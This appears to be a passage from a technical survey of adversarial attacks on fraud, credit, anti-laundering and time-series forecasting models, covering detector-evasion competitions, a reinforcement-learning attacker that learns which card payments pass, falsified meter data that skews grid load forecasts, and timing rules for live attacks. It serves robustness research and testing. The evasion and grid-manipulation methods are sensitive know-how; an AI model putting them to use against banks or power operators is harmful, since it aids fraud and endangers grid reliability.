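With full access, the best attack lowered the ROC AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25 after roughly two weeks of competition. Against unseen models, attacks lowered it by only about 0.05 on average.

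The winning attacker used a brute-force search that generated 10,000 candidate changes at each step, kept the best 100 and repeated this until it had used up the allowed changes. To judge candidates, the search switched at random between the GRU and an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models. The attacker hoped that changes that fooled both would also fool someone else's model. Each boosted-tree model was much less accurate than the original model, but this did not harm the attack.

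The winning defenders used boosted trees on totals and averages from the history. They also trained a filter to recognise payments that an attacker had probably inserted, and removed those before scoring. Zaytsev and colleagues then tested the leading models against several attacks. The table shows part of the results.

| ROC AUC of the model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack prepared on the single network | Attack prepared on one tree model |
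|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| The same network, averaged over nine random samples of the history | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| One boosted-tree model | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Five tree models, three of them without features an attacker can change | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Boosted trees with the filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

An attack prepared on a different type of model from its target did little more damage than random changes. The mixture of five models fell to 0.53 because it contained the tree model used to prepare the attack. On a second dataset, about clients leaving a bank, three changes lowered the neural network's score from 0.77 to 0.37, but the filtered trees stayed at 0.80.

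None of the attacks in the comparison was prepared on the complete filtered model, so the filter's success shows resistance to transferred attacks but not to an attacker who has a copy of the filter. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) reports a similar defence for malware, where attackers hide harmful actions among harmless ones and the detector keeps only the actions it considers critical. That defence might also fail against an attacker who knows which actions the detector considers critical.

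Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to keep the model secret. This agrees with the earlier *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), which found that extra knowledge did not significantly raise an attacker's success until the attacker knew everything about the system. However, in the study by Fursov and colleagues, attacks built on a surrogate GRU changed between a third and four fifths of the target GRU's predictions without access to its weights. Keeping the weights secret may therefore protect a bank much less if an attacker can guess the type of model and get similar data. If the model does leak, the competition suggests that the bank has about two weeks to respond.

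The competition was also unrealistic in two respects. Its rules let attackers alter payments, whereas a real client can usually only add them. The ROC AUC also falls when a reliable client starts to look risky, which no loan applicant would want. A bank testing a credit model should attack only the records of clients the model would reject, then count how many of those clients it accepts.

### FRAUD-RLA: learning from accepted and declined payments

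The attackers in both studies had data to practise on, but FRAUD-RLA (Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) starts with none and learns from the detector's outputs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards.

The agent controls some features of a payment (x_c), only knows others (x_k) and can't see the rest (x_u). Each round has five steps:

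1. The agent receives x_k, such as the brand of the card.
2. A small neural network turns x_k into a normal distribution over the features the agent controls. The distribution includes correlations, because a luxury shop, for example, tends to go with a high amount.
3. The agent draws x_c at random from this distribution.
4. The detector judges the whole payment, and the agent receives the reward 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u). Here f is 1 if the detector blocks the payment and 0 if it accepts it.
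5. Proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm that keeps each update small, makes rewarded choices more likely.

The agent can try new kinds of payment by widening the distribution, or repeat what has worked by narrowing it.

The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with imitation attacks, which drew payments from a distribution fitted to at least 1,000 genuine ones. In the table, success is the share of all attempts so far that passed.

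| Test | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, card and terminal histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated payments, card and terminal histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, 50% of features hidden and 25% fixed | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real payments, 50% of features hidden and 25% fixed | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

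The first two rows show the tests that most resemble a thief using a stolen card. The neural network was almost useless against FRAUD-RLA. The random forest let through 28% of the attack's payments, but it already missed about 18% of ordinary simulated frauds, and imitation did nearly as well as FRAUD-RLA. Both detectors caught about the same share of frauds before the attack, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

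European cardholders made the real payments in September 2013. To protect privacy, the publishers had combined most of the original columns into new ones that have no individual meaning. Lunghi and colleagues therefore chose at random which columns the agent controlled. A thief could not set these columns directly, so the results show how fast the agent learns rather than which payments a thief could make.

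### Is the feedback realistic?

The basic signal in FRAUD-RLA is realistic, because a thief finds out at once whether a payment went through. It is less realistic that the agent always gets another attempt, since the detector's decision blocks the card as well as the payment. Against the random forest, 4,000 attempts at a 28% success rate mean 2,880 blocked payments and potentially as many lost cards. Against the neural network, the agent would lose about 60 cards in its first 300 attempts, which is far more plausible for an organised group.

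The reward may also overstate the agent's success. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators may review a payment after it has gone through and then block the card. The agent would then have recorded a reward for a choice that led to its detection. The 2025 paper leaves such delays to future work, along with categorical features and limits on how often a card can pay. The detector also stays the same for all 4,000 attempts, whereas a bank might retrain it during that time.

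FRAUD-RLA's largest simplification is that every round is independent and brings a new payment with new hidden features, so one attempt never affects the next. In the worked example, a 150-euro payment changed the features of the 600-euro payment after it. An agent that used a card several times would have to plan ahead, because a payment that passes now could lead the model to block a larger one later.

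The test data contained equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, an assumption that favours the bank. On the simulated data, the random forest's reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments. Few banks could tolerate that many false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them would let more fraud through. The success rates are therefore not a simple upper limit on what a learning attacker could do, and are more useful for comparing detectors under identical conditions.

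### Evidence from real payment sequences

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies about 26 million payment events at the payment company Ant International and supports the idea that fraudsters respond to feedback. Its system, PaySeqGen, looks for a reward that would explain the recorded fraud, rather than assuming fraudsters' goals in advance. It repeatedly compares real sequences with generated ones and raises the reward for behaviour that the generated ones lack. The reward for an action can depend on what happened just before, so switching cards after a rejection can be rewarded differently from switching after a success.

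In one real sequence, the system highlighted quick retries with several cards after rejections, followed by retries at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment. Some fraudsters evidently adjust to rejections, but the pattern is rare, and honest customers sometimes retry this way too. If one sequence in a hundred ended in fraud, only about 14% of the matches would be fraudulent.

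Ant International added the generated sequences to the training data of two detectors and tested the detectors on live traffic for 30 days. The share of all frauds that fell within the 2% of payments ranked riskiest rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. In an offline test with XGBoost, however, repeating real frauds in the training data worked better than adding generated ones. Both tests measured detection of fraud that was already happening, and neither included an attacker who adapts to the new detector.

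Such an attacker would have a head start, because thieves see the result of a payment long before the bank gets the payment's label. Tan, Ma and Zhang (*SR-Fraud*, 2026) designed a detector around this problem at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They warn that short bursts of fraud can cause losses before a bank retrains its model.

Money launderers can also hide their activity by changing who pays whom. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on models that read a whole network of accounts. The attacker redirects a limited number of payments to other accounts but keeps each payment's sender the same. A penalty discourages the attacker from changing how many times money returns to its starting account after two or three transfers, because a bank could monitor those counts. On synthetic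 and realistic laundering data, these attacks hid far more activity than changes chosen without learning. The attacker knew the model, the labels and the entire network, which no single bank customer would know.

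## Testing time-series forecasters

The fraud and credit models discussed so far choose between classes, so an attack on one either changes the decision or fails. A load forecaster outputs 96 numbers, and almost any change to its input moves them a little, so a tester measures how far an attack moves the forecast and in which direction.

Researchers first attacked time-series classifiers, which assign a whole series to a class, such as labelling a wearable device's sensor readings "walking" or "falling". *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, cites an experiment in which a one-step gradient attack cut a network's accuracy on such a task from 95.1% to 3.4%. According to *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), attacks also misled classifiers that only compare the distances between series. *INTARG* (2026)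 describes attacks that transferred from one classifier to another, and *GENADA* (2026) trains a generative model to produce transferable changes directly. The first attacks on forecasters used the same methods but replaced the classification loss with the squared forecast error.

### Attacking before the truth is known

The attacker doesn't know the true load, but can use the clean forecast (the one made from the unaltered window) in its place. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both take this approach. An untargeted attack then pushes the forecast as far as possible from the clean one.

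Moving a forecast does not necessarily make it worse. Suppose the clean forecast is 500 megawatts and the load turns out to be 520. An attack that moves the forecast to 540 shifts it by 40 megawatts but leaves the error at 20, and one that moves it to 515 makes it more accurate. When testing on past data, it is best to hide the true values from the attack and use them only to score the result.

### Choosing a false forecast

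In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false forecast and changes the input to bring the model's output as close to it as possible. Zhang and colleagues build these targets from the clean forecast:

y(t) = a · forecast(t) + c(t)

Here *a* scales the forecast, and *c*(*t*) adds an amount that can vary by hour. The table shows some targets for a four-hour forecast, in megawatts.

| Target | a | c(t) | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
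|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast | 1 | 0 | 500 | 520 | 540 | 520 |
| Scaling | 0.95 | 0 | 475 | 494 | 513 | 494 |
| Flipping | −1 | 1,040 | 540 | 520 | 500 | 520 |
| Drifting | 1 | −10t | 490 | 500 | 510 | 480 |
| Local offset | 1 | −40 in hour 3 only | 500 | 520 | 500 | 520 |

Zhang and colleagues flip forecasts with c(t) = 0, which would turn a load of 500 megawatts into −500. Adding twice the average, here 1,040 megawatts, to the flipped forecast keeps the load positive while still swapping the peaks and troughs. The trader in the earlier threat model, who wants the average forecast to be at least 5% too low, could use the scaling target.

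Two studies from 2019 show how attacks with such targets could affect a power grid. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, an attack changed the temperature inputs by at most 1°F to push a load forecast up for 150 hours and then down for the next 150. Some forecasts moved by more than 500 megawatts. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, changes of up to 4°F lowered forecasts by over 1,000 megawatts. In one simulated case, the operator left a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and the midday load exceeded the capacity of the generators that were running. In others, the generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow the real load. A local offset in the forecast just before the day's steepest rise in load might therefore do more harm than a larger average error.

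Liu and colleagues used random noise as the target, which corresponds to a = 0 and a random c(t). They attacked forecasters based on large language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long been superseded. The attack needs only queries. The attacker makes a small random change to the window, checks whether the forecast moves towards the target, and uses the result to choose the direction of a larger change. They could change each reading by at most 2% of the dataset's mean.

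As a control, Liu and colleagues added random noise of the same size as the attack to the input. On traffic data from Istanbul, the attack raised the squared error of the GPT-4 forecaster from 0.805 to 1.417, while noise raised it only to 0.883. But on one set of readings from electricity transformers, Time-LLM, a forecaster that adapts a language model, had a slightly higher error under noise (0.102) than under attack (0.099). Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than smaller specialised ones. On the same electricity readings, however, the attack raised the error of TimeGPT, a large pretrained forecaster, by only 2% and that of the smaller TimesNet by 11%.

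### Limiting the number and size of changes

Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of readings that change, r, and the size of each change, ε, because changing one meter reading by a large amount is a different task from changing a week of readings slightly. With a window of 128 readings and r = 0.25, the attacker can change 32 readings, by default the most recent ones.

The limit on changes to the input is ε times the input's variance, so that the same ε can be used for different series. This makes the limit depend on the units. A load with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts has a variance of 2,500, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 625 megawatts. If the same load is recorded in gigawatts, the limit shrinks to about 0.6 megawatts. The formula gives a sensible limit, 12.5 megawatts, only if the series is first rescaled to have a variance of 1. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation instead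 would avoid the problem.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) replaces the fixed budget with an alarm. The operator compares incoming readings with earlier forecasts and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. The attacker can make any change that doesn't raise more alarms than usual. This is closer to the limits a real attacker faces, but the measured robustness depends on the alarm as well as the forecaster. In one test, on the electricity use of a single large customer, the threshold produced two or three false alarms a year.

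### Six time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on many datasets and used on new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them on eight datasets covering energy, weather, road traffic, web operations, births and sales. The models read 128 past values, and most forecasts were 48 steps long.

The study used PGD with 300 steps on models with usable gradients. It also used two attacks that need only queries. The stronger of the two, SimBA, adds a pattern of changes to the window. If that doesn't help, it subtracts the pattern, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to the next one. Wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the window, worked better than changes to single readings.

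Zhang and colleagues measure the damage by the relative error deviation (RED):

untargeted RED = (attacked error − clean error) / clean error

targeted RED = (clean distance to target − attacked distance to target) / clean distance to target

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. An untargeted RED of 1 means the error has doubled, and a targeted RED of 1 means the forecast has reached the target exactly.

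The paper's pseudocode calculates the untargeted RED against the clean forecast, which would make the clean error zero. But one published score is negative, which means the attacked forecast had a smaller error than the clean one. That is impossible if the clean error is zero, so the published scores must use the true values instead.

The table gives the untargeted RED, averaged over 16 budgets.

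| Model | Clean error, electricity | PGD, electricity | SimBA, electricity | PGD, all eight datasets | SimBA, all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.27 | 27.25 | 1.45 | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
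| Chronos | 0.28 | not run | 0.05 | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.34 | not run | 0.53 | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's error rose by about 15 to 49 times its clean value. No other model's error rose by more than 1.63 times. The extreme figures all come from one version of one model, although the paper describes the vulnerability as common to current foundation models. They are also weak evidence about the "minimal" changes the paper mentions, because the averages include budgets that set ε = 1 and let the attack change every reading.

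A RED can also be high because the model's clean error is very low. On the US births data, TimesFM had a clean error of 0.02, so a RED of 30 corresponds to an attacked error of roughly 0.6. On the web data, its clean error was 0.91, so a RED of about 15 corresponds to an attacked error of around 14. The attacked forecast on the web data is far less usable, although its RED is half as large.

The PGD results matter more for these models than for a forecaster that an operator has trained in-house. The study used the officially released weights unchanged. If an operator does the same, an attacker can download an exact copy of the model and test attacks on it. The attacker would still have to learn which model the operator uses and how the operator prepares the data.

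The most recent readings had the most influence on the forecast. Zhang and colleagues identified the 25 readings with the largest gradients in each window, and these were usually near the end. An attacker who controls a meter for only a few hours may therefore do much of the damage possible with access to the whole window.

Longer windows made clean forecasts more accurate but attacks more harmful. When an attacker could change half of the readings, extending the window from 128 to 512 values raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. But the longer window also let the attacker change 256 readings instead of 64. Su and colleagues, who tested a forecaster trained on the transformer data, found instead that attacks grew weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120 values. A tester can isolate the effect of window length by keeping the number of changed readings fixed.

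The targeted attacks on TimesFM also worked well. PGD closed 58% of the gap to a flipped forecast and almost 80% of the gap to a drifting one. Changing only part of the forecast was harder, and PGD closed 29% of the gap when the target altered just the last quarter of the forecast.

A model that withstands attacks may still be sensitive to faulty data. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on inputs with structural faults, such as disrupted relations between series. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the more accurate models on clean data, but faults increased their errors by the largest percentages. Newer versions of these models also need their own tests. *EIDOS* (2026) reports that random noise of 0.8 standard deviations raised the error score of Chronos-2, a successor to Chronos, from 0.48 to 0.72.

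### When gradient attacks find little

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, even though it used less information. Judged by PGD alone, TimeMoE would look like one of the most robust models in the table. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each part of the input to a few of its many subnetworks. A small change to the input can change which subnetworks are used, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the gradient. An attacker with the weights can also run SimBA on their own copy, so a model's white-box result should be the worse of its PGD and SimBA results.

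Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into a fixed set of bins, so a small change in a reading often has no effect, as with tree ensembles. For this reason, the study did not run PGD on them. SimBA raised TabPFN-TS's error by as much as 2.5 times its clean value, and the missing PGD results are not evidence that either model is robust.

Query attacks can also be too weak. ZOO, the other query attack in the study, estimates gradients from small changes to the input, and it did the least damage. It was limited to 500 queries, and estimating the full gradient for a window of 128 readings takes 256, so it could not complete two estimates.

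Some of the targeted scores also come from failed searches. When PGD tried to shift only the last quarter of UniTS's forecast, the RED was −6.2, meaning the forecast ended up about seven times as far from the target as before. Leaving the input unaltered gives a RED of 0. Since the attacker knows the target, an attack that keeps its best attempt, including the unaltered window, should never score below 0.

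PGD can fail even on a smooth model with good gradients if its steps are too short. Anand and Pappas tested Spacetime, a state-space model that summarises the past in a few internal variables and updates them with mostly linear equations. Because the model is nearly linear, raising every reading by 10% raises the forecast by about 10%. Their gradient-free attack therefore multiplies the whole window by one number, chosen to stay just below the alarm threshold. For example, if the forecast has an L2 norm of 2,000 and the alarm goes off at a distance of 400, the attacker can scale the readings by almost 1.2.

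This simple scaling attack caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. On the births data, the average error was 379.1 without an attack, 379.5 under PGD and 922.4 under the scaling attack. A tester who ran only PGD would have judged the model almost perfectly robust. However, the scaling attack uses the true future values to calculate how large a change it can make, and a real attacker wouldn't have those values.

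### One change for each reading

The attacks above treat each window separately, so they ignore the rule that a falsified reading must have the same value in every window that contains it. Su and colleagues call changes that respect this rule temporally unified adversarial perturbations. If v(t) is the reading at time t and p(t) its change, the window that starts at time n receives the changes

δₙ = ( p(n), p(n+1), …, p(n+95) ), with |p(t)| ≤ ε · |v(t)|

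The attacker chooses one series of changes p and cuts it into windows, so two windows can never disagree about a reading.

Su and colleagues find p by adding the gradients from all windows that contain a reading. The table shows one step with three windows of three hours each. A positive number means raising the reading would increase that window's forecast error.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
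|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window A | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | | |
| Window B | | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | |
| Window C | | | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Change | Up | Up | Down | Down | Up |

An attack on window A alone would raise the reading for hour 3, but windows B and C outweigh it, so the attack lowers the reading in all three. With a step of 1%, a reading of 500 becomes 495. The attack then recalculates the gradients from the changed series and takes another step, for ten steps in all, never moving a reading by more than 10%. Like CAPGD, it uses momentum.

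Su and colleagues tested four forecasters on three datasets. For comparison, they adapted older attacks by calculating changes for each window separately and picking one of the conflicting changes for each reading at random. The table shows the average increase in squared error when the attacker had the forecaster's weights.

| Dataset | Adapted PGD | Best adapted attack | Gradient accumulation |
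|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Road traffic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Picking changes at random is a weak way to adapt PGD, because it mixes changes designed to work together with changes designed for other windows. This may explain part of gradient accumulation's advantage. Gradient accumulation also transferred better between models, although the effect was smaller. On the transformer data, its attacks prepared on one model raised the error of the others by an average of 6.5%, compared with 4.3% for the best adapted attack.

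Forecasters look much more fragile when an attack can give the same reading different values in different windows. On the traffic data, gradient attacks that could do this raised TimesNet's error by 60% to 105%, while the attack that kept each reading consistent across windows raised it by 15%. Most of the damage from the inconsistent attacks therefore came from changes that nobody could make to a single stored series.

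A live attacker still could not carry out the consistent attack. To choose the change for Tuesday noon, it uses every window that contains that hour, the last of which ends 95 hours later. It also uses the true load for the 96 hours after that window, so it looks almost eight days ahead. The attacker could use the clean forecast in place of the true load, but would still lack the later readings, a problem that attacks made as the data arrive have to solve.

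The increase of 10.9% found by Su and colleagues does not contradict the increases of 15 to 49 times found by Zhang and colleagues. Su and colleagues report squared error, which rises faster than absolute error when large misses grow. Their average absolute error on the transformer data rose by only 6.7%, equivalent to a RED of 0.067, while TimesFM had a RED of 32 on similar data. But the remaining gap has several possible causes:

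- Su and colleagues tested models trained on each dataset, and Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained ones.
- One budget was 10% of each reading, and the other depended on the variance of the window.
- One attack used a single change per reading and the true outcomes, and the other attacked each window separately and used the clean forecast.

To find out how much each difference matters, a tester would have to run both attacks on the same model with the same budget in megawatts. The tester would also have to set that budget before rescaling the data. If the average load is 500 megawatts and the standard deviation is 50, a reading of 510 becomes 0.2 after standardisation. A 10% change to the standardised value corresponds to 1 megawatt, but a 10% change to the original reading is 51 megawatts.

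### Fre-CW and the frequency-domain loss

Mean squared error compares a forecast with its target hour by hour, so it does not directly measure whether the forecast has the right daily cycle or whether the attack has added jitter to a smooth input. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second loss for these patterns. It uses the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In hourly load data, for instance, a wave that repeats every 24 hours is usually strong.

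Fre-CW adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to forecasts. With F for the Fourier transform and y′ for the target, it uses

time loss = size of δ + mean squared error between f(x + δ) and y′

frequency loss = |F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y′)|

total loss = α · frequency loss + (1 − α) · time loss

The first part of the frequency loss keeps the altered input similar to the original, and the second moves the forecast's cycles towards those of the target, y′. One equation in the paper uses the clean forecast instead of y′ in the second part, which would keep the forecast from changing, but the paper's algorithm uses the target, as this description does. The attack takes up to 100 optimisation steps and limits each change to 0.25 on the normalised series. The best results came with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

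Feng and colleagues tested Fre-CW on six datasets with two forecasters, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. The target was the true series plus 10%. The table shows the average absolute distance between PatchTST's forecasts and the target.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| Electricity transformers, hourly | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |

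On the electricity data, PGD closed 25% of the gap, the Carlini–Wagner attack 34% and Fre-CW 38%. Switching from PGD to Carlini–Wagner therefore added 9 percentage points, and including the frequency loss added another 4. In one untargeted test, on the hourly transformer data, PGD raised the error more than Fre-CW did (to 0.531 versus 0.498), although the paper says that Fre-CW outperformed the baselines.

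The targeted results are also hard to interpret because the target contains the true future values. On the hourly transformer data, the clean forecast was 0.405 from the truth and 0.420 from the target, so nearly all of the initial distance was ordinary forecast error. An attack that reduces this distance may correct the forecast as much as falsify it. If the target were instead the clean forecast plus 10%, any movement towards it would be due to the attack.

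## Attacks that must be made as the data arrive

The attack by Su and colleagues, which makes the same change to a reading in every window that contains it, needs almost eight days of future data. An attacker who falsifies a live feed has no future data. At noon on Tuesday, they know the load only up to noon. They also can't alter Monday's readings, or the noon reading once they have let it through.

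### The limits on a live attacker

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, write these limits as a rule for the change r at time t:

r(t) = g( x(1), x(2), …, x(t − d − 1) )

The x values are the readings so far, g is the attacker's method of choosing a change, and d is the number of time steps of delay while the attacker computes the change and carries it out. With hourly readings, the change at noon can depend on readings up to 11:00 if there is no delay, but only on those up to 9:00 if the delay is two hours.

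The rule covers an attacker who must choose what to add to a signal before seeing it, for example by playing noise over a person's speech. An attacker who controls a meter's connection has a slight advantage, because they can read the true noon value before passing on a false one. As readings arrive, both attackers learn more about the series but have fewer readings left to change.

An attacker can also run out of time to compute the changes. Gong and colleagues mention a method that takes about an hour to prepare one altered speech recording. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) shortens the wait by doing part of the work in advance. It attacks a set of sample images, picks the pattern of changes that correlates best with the others, and starts from that pattern when a new image arrives. This made PGD up to 12 times faster. Speed matters much more for an attack on a trading system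 that acts within milliseconds than for one on a load forecaster that gets one reading an hour.

The budget can also limit the average change over the whole stream, as in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023). The attacker can then carry unused budget forward. If the average limit is 5 megawatts per reading and the attacker leaves ten readings alone, they can change the eleventh by 55. The paper's live attack looks for the smallest change to the newest input that causes an error, makes it if the accumulated budget allows, and otherwise waits. This is greedy, because it uses the budget on the first error it can cause even if a later one would do more harm. A tester who uses an average limit should also cap each single change, or the attack may build up enough budget for one implausible jump.

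Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for models that add random noise to their inputs, average performance can fall by at most w · ψ(ε), where w is the window length and ψ(ε) grows with the average change ε. If ψ(ε) is 0.1, performance with a window of two inputs falls by at most 20 percentage points. With a window of 96 readings, the limit is 960 points, which guarantees nothing. The limit loosens with w because each altered reading can affect w predictions.

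### A policy learned from an attacker with foresight

Gong and colleagues attacked a model that sorts one-second recordings into ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go". The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each lasting a hundredth of a second, and had to decide when to play them. The policy that makes this decision is a neural network, built as follows:

1. An "expert" attack gets the complete recording. It tries many sets of five times, keeps and recombines the best, and settles on the set that most lowers the model's confidence in its original answer.
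2. The expert repeats this for more than 20,000 recordings.
3. A recurrent network learns to predict the expert's five times from only the part of the recording heard so far.
4. In a live attack, the network revises its five times every hundredth of a second. As soon as one of them is due or already past, it plays the burst.

This is imitation learning. Plain trial and error would be harder, because the attacker finds out only at the end of the recording whether the bursts worked.

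The expert changed the model's answer on up to 90.5% of recordings, while the live policy changed it on up to 43.5%. At most of the noise levels, the live policy succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the expert. In one recording, the live policy had played three of its five bursts before its estimates settled.

Missing information about the future explains only part of this gap. The bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times on average. But even when the network had the whole recording, its predictions were off by 0.1091 seconds, so most of the timing error came from imperfect imitation. The expert is hard to copy because its search is partly random and can give different answers for the same recording. A better policy might come much closer to 90.5%, so 43.5% should not be taken as the upper limit for live attackers.

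### A change prepared in advance

An attacker who can't see future data can also prepare one pattern of changes that works on most inputs. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, tested this on models that use 25 minutes of share prices to predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next five. They computed each pattern from 120 price snapshots taken over three days in January 2018, then added it to snapshots from the following six weeks to try to make the model predict a rise every time. The changes averaged 0.02% of the share price.

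On average, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of the altered snapshots, although only half of the snapshots came before one. Random changes of the same size changed the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The attack generally weakened over the weeks and did worst in the fifth, when the market fell sharply. Drift therefore weakens prepared attacks as well as models, and a tester should report how old the attacker's data were.

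The test used separate snapshots. On a live feed, the 25-minute windows overlap, so the attacker would need a pattern that still works when each price can be changed only once.

### Two attacks for ten inputs

So far the attacker has chosen what to change. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies which inputs to attack when the attacker can attack only k of n inputs, since every attempt adds to the risk of detection. The attacker sees how much an attack on the current input would achieve and must decide immediately whether to make it, because they can't return to that input later.

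This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or refuse each one on the spot. A good strategy is to refuse the first few candidates, whatever their quality, and use them to set a standard for the rest. The paper's rule, VIRTUAL+, works like this for two attacks:

1. Watch the first t inputs without attacking, and remember the two highest values.
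2. Attack the next input that beats the lower of the two, and put its value on the list in place of the one it beat.
3. Stop after two attacks.

On a long stream, it is best to watch the first 38% of the inputs, and with ten inputs, the first four. In this example, the value is how many megawatts an attack would lower the forecast by.

| Input | Value | Two best before it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
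| 1 to 4 | 12, 30, 18, 25 | | Watch |
| 5 | 20 | 30, 25 | Let it pass |
| 6 | 28 | 30, 25 | Attack |
| 7 | 14 | 30, 28 | Let it pass |
| 8 | 41 | 30, 28 | Attack |
| 9 | 35 | 41, 30 | No attacks left |
| 10 | 22 | 41, 35 | No attacks left |

The attacker gains 69 megawatts. If they had seen all the inputs in advance, they would have chosen inputs 8 and 9 and gained 76, while two random choices would gain 49 on average. Over all possible orders of arrival, the rule selects each of the two best inputs 47.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random choices. In about 46% of orders, the attacker reaches the end with at least one attack unused, so they should use any remaining attacks on the last inputs.

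The calculation assumes that the inputs arrive in random order, which is rarely true of a time series. If the value of an attack rises and falls with the load and the attacker starts watching at midnight, they will set their standard by the low overnight values and use both attacks early in the morning, before the peak. Comparing each hour with the same hour on previous days would work better. The rule also treats each attack as separate, although a false reading stays in the forecaster's window for days.

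### When a weaker attack does better

An attacker without the target's weights has to estimate these values on a surrogate. Mladenovic and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 40-step PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The table shows how many of 1,000 permitted attacks fooled the target.

| Images | Choice of targets | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 59.2% | 68.6% |
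| CIFAR-10 | VIRTUAL+ | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | Random | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet | VIRTUAL+ | 95.8% | 76.4% |

PGD is stronger when the images to attack are picked at random but weaker when they are chosen using the surrogate's loss. It often reaches a high loss on the surrogate even when the altered image fails to fool the target model, so that loss is a less reliable guide to which images to pick. But on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD kept a small lead on chosen images, 94.2% to 91.7%.

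The choice of targets can also make a robust model look much worse. On an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits, FGSM succeeded on 2.1% of random targets but on 68.2% when VIRTUAL+ picked ten. Some of those ten may have needed no attack, because the score includes digits that the model would have misread anyway. Even so, an average over all inputs can hide a few vulnerable ones that an attacker would look for.

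### INTARG: attacking when the forecast is uncertain

*INTARG* proposes a way to decide when to attack a forecaster of electricity use. It assumes the attacker has full access to the model and can see and alter incoming data, but has only a limited stretch of recent history. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts the next minute's reading.

For each minute, INTARG also computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next reading with a chosen probability. It keeps a list of recent interval widths and attacks when the current width is among the largest. For example, with a target attack rate of 10% and a list of 100 widths, it attacks when the current interval is about as wide as the ten widest. The threshold moves with the data, so the attack rate stays roughly constant under drift.

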